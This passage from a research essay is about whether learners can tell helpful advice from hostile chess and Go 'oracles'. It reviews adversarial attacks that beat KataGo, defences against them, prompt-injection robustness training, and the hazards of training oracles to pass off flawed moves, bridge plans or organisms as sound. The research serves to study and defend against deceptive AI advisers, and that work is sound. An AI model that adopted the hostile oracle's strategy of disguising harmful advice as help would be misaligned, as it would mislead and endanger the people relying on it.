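| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%, improving on eight concepts, staying level on three and getting worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because this pattern of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. Even with an error of 0.3, chance alone would be unlikely to produce the average gain.

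It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts. No control group took both tests without studying the solutions in between, so an easier second set of puzzles could explain the improvement. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players.

### When a good idea looks like sabotage

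The grandmasters knew that AlphaZero's solutions were sincere, but a learner with an oracle of unknown type would not. One of the puzzles shows why this is difficult. AlphaZero, playing White, uses a bishop to provoke Black into moving a pawn near the black king from h7 to h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and has the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing. The grandmaster chose a more natural bishop move and missed the idea.

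A friendly oracle could recommend this sacrifice when the pawn is on h6, and a hostile one could recommend it when the pawn is on h7. The learner would have to understand why that one square matters. Better play therefore gives a friendly oracle more to offer, but also gives a hostile one more losing moves to pass off as brilliant.

An oracle that explains its moves might reduce this problem. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a strong chess network. In each round of training, the model analysed the positions after its most promising moves, combined these analyses into an explanation of the current position, and learned to produce such explanations directly. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on the website Lichess.

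This is evidence that a program can play very well and give fluent reasons for its moves. But language models judged the fluency and coherence of the explanations, so the evaluation does not show whether people learn from them. A similar method might also train a hostile oracle to give equally fluent reasons for a losing move. A useful explanation must give the learner something to check, such as what happens to the queen sacrifice when the pawn is on h7.

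### A trick that self-play missed

The best-documented case of deception that nobody designed comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture enclosed groups of stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, which had learned through self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo did not change during this training. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies, but the researchers did not show it any tricks.

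A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well and won on points under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary. This one lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play much better than any person. Even with ten million search steps, KataGo lost 72% of the time.

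Both adversaries play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but they are very good at exploiting KataGo. This supports the claim that training can find deceptive strategies that people did not devise. People could also understand the strategies, since human experts learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

The result is less encouraging about using self-play to find such strategies. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, yet it had not learned to avoid the ring trick. An idealised form of self-play provably reaches an equilibrium in which no opponent can exploit the program, but KataGo's actual training did not. Researchers found the trick by training an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo.

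The adversary also played openly against KataGo, so it never had to pass off a bad suggestion as help. The evolved imposters in the GAMBIT chess teams are closer to hostile oracles, because they had to argue for bad moves without being caught.

### Did later defences close the gap?

Two years after the original attack, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring trick to its self-play. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. They also trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was at fault. Finally, they trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives results for programs using 65,536 search steps per move.

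| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Examples of the trick added to self-play | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different network | 78% |

The defences did help. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained with, and some new attacks failed when it searched further. One separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. People found these variations no harder to handle than the original, while the programs had to learn each one almost from scratch.

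Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and approach gets little incentive to explore unusual positions. It may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that usually works but fails badly on groups that form rings.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play agents in small poker games and other environments were brittle when an adversary blocked selected moves, and did not recover with further training. Within one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random blocking grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. A chess learner trained with one hostile oracle could have the same weakness, and more training of the same kind may not help.

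More varied opponents might help. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. The bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their nine-round experiment. They suggest faster ways of generating attacks and training methods that maintain a variety of strategies.

Attackers that keep learning are also better training partners than fixed ones. *GPT-Red* (2026) compared ways of training language models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. Models trained against attackers that learned through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This supports training the learner alongside a hostile oracle that adapts to it, but does not show that the learner would withstand a new oracle trained specifically to exploit it,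 a test that the Go programs failed.

### New ways of using doubtful advice

Nobody seems to have trained a learner with both kinds of oracle, so no experiment shows whether it would find a new way to use their advice. DeepRole learned to play against hidden enemies, but its designers had given it Bayes' rule for judging who those enemies were. OpenAI's verifier learned to recognise the provers' writing styles, a poor method that it probably found itself.

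Some recent methods train part of the skill. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a language model first solves a problem it reliably gets right. The same model then acts as a "polluter" and rewrites a short stretch of the reasoning to include an error. The model then has to reach the right answer from the corrupted reasoning. As the model gets better at this, the polluter has to find more effective errors, and the model gets practice in detecting and repairing them.

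This resembles learning to cope with a hostile adviser, but the model doesn't have to determine whether the source is friendly. It can also already solve the problem, whereas a chess learner needs the oracle because it can't find the best move alone.

A learner may also earn its reward in a way its designers did not want. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker to disguise harmful requests and a defender to refuse them. If all the requests were harmful, the defender could succeed by refusing everything. The attacker therefore also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, so the defender has to tell the two kinds apart.

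In the chess design, the friendly oracles likewise give the learner a reason to accept some advice. The learner could still settle on refusing all advice, which is a strategy people already know, or on relying on a private code, which people could not use.

### Learning to persuade the wrong mind

The four programs in Miller and colleagues' design would practise with one another. That may be enough to learn chess, but it may not teach an oracle what persuades or misleads people, because a move that looks good to a program may not look good to a person.

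Miller and colleagues give the example of drawn positions. These all end in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a perfect player that ignored its opponent's weaknesses would rate them all the same. Yet some are so simple that a grandmaster will never lose them, while others require the defender to find a long series of difficult moves. Strong players steer toward positions that their opponents will find difficult. To do this against people, an oracle has to know which positions people find difficult. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the grandmaster study, notes that AlphaZero assumes optimal play, while people also exploit each other's errors.

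The Go experiments show how different the weaknesses of programs and people can be. The ring trick defeats programs that no person can beat in an ordinary game, but amateurs can easily defend against it. A hostile oracle trained against such a program might learn tricks that people would see through. The learner would learn to resist those tricks, but its success would be weak evidence of how well people could resist an oracle that understood them.

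Tricks carry over between similar victims. The ring trick worked against several other superhuman Go programs without further training, and the original adversary even won 2.5% of its games against the program with the new type of network. A trained oracle's methods would therefore be more likely to work on people if the learner it trained with made mistakes like those people make. The programs that predict human chess moves could be a starting point for such a learner.

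Training needs a machine learner at first, because a program can play millions of games quickly. Miller and colleagues suggest that people could take over as the learner once the oracles exist, and that the oracles could learn from those games how to help or sabotage people. This would make the experiment more relevant, but people could supply only a small fraction of the games. It would also deliberately teach the hostile oracle how to deceive people.

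### Would the lessons hold for a far stronger adviser?

Researchers could vary the oracle's computing power and see how the learner's threshold changes. For example, they might find that the learner ignores all advice below a prior of 20% when the oracle searches ten times as many positions as the learner, and below 30% when it searches a thousand times as many. They could then try to extrapolate to larger gaps.

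Chess limits how far this can go, because no oracle can do better than perfect play. Databases contain the right answer for every position in endgames with at most six pieces, so researchers could study an oracle that plays these endgames perfectly. A more intelligent oracle could improve on it only by understanding the learner better. Advice about medicine or engineering has no known limit of this kind, and the oracle could choose from a far wider range of answers.

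Playing strength may also be the wrong measure of the gap. The Go adversaries were much weaker than KataGo by ordinary standards but still beat it, because they had learned in training where it fails. Two oracles with the same chess rating could therefore pose very different risks to a learner, depending on how much each had learned about that learner's weaknesses. An experiment that increased only the oracle's search would not detect this difference.

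Miller and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with other games, message lengths and skill gaps, which would test how far its results generalise. They expect Go and chess variants to be easy extensions, but think researchers would learn more from games with chance, hidden information, more than two players or non-zero-sum payoffs.

If learners coped in a similar way across all of these, that would be better evidence about a powerful oracle than any result from chess alone. But the evidence would still come from games with fixed rules and a clear score, and the oracles in them may be far less able to manipulate people than a powerful one.

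Their warning about false confidence has a close parallel in Go. After KataGo trained on examples of the ring trick, it never lost to the original adversary. A developer who stopped testing then could have concluded that the problem was solved. But Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose from zero to as high as 92%. A developer who has outsmarted one chess oracle is in a similar position, except that the next oracle may be much more capable and the first mistake may be irreversible.

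### The danger of building hostile advisers

A losing chess move harms nobody outside the game, but the same training in other fields could produce dangerous information. In the bridge example from Miller and colleagues, a successful hostile oracle would produce plans for a bridge with a hidden, catastrophic flaw. Someone with bad intentions could use the plans to fool real bridge builders. They could also cause harm by accident if somebody mislabelled them and an engineer built the bridge without knowing about the flaw.

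Miller and colleagues' most extreme example is a learner that tries to design beneficial organisms in a virtual world. If the hostile oracle were rewarded most for getting the learner to design a deadly, self-reproducing virus, the training would amount to a search for biological weapons that look beneficial. They compare the general problem to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous to understand it.

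As a precaution, they suggest that in some circumstances researchers could erase what the hostile oracles had learned before anyone saw it. This would defeat much of the experiment's purpose, which is to study the strategies that the oracles and the learner develop. Researchers could still record whether the learner benefited from advice, but they could not examine how the oracle had fooled it. It would then be harder to tell whether the learner could really judge advice or had benefited only because of a private code or a weak hostile oracle.

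Varying the tasks as planned adds to the risk. Bridges and organisms are closer than chess positions to what people would ask a powerful oracle about, so a hidden flaw in them could do more damage. Researchers could limit this risk by choosing artificial tasks whose hidden flaws have no use outside the simulation, such as finding the best inputs to an invented mathematical function.

People could also use hostile oracles, or the knowledge of how to train them, to deceive others. Miller and colleagues answer that if such oracles will exist anyway, their research would provide practice in detecting and resisting them. This argument has become stronger since 2020, because researchers have already trained language models to hide errors in solutions and to turn votes against innocent players. But the argument justifies training a new hostile adviser only if researchers can learn more about defence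 from it than from existing ones. An oracle that is good only at chess meets that condition more easily than one trained on people to persuade them on any subject.
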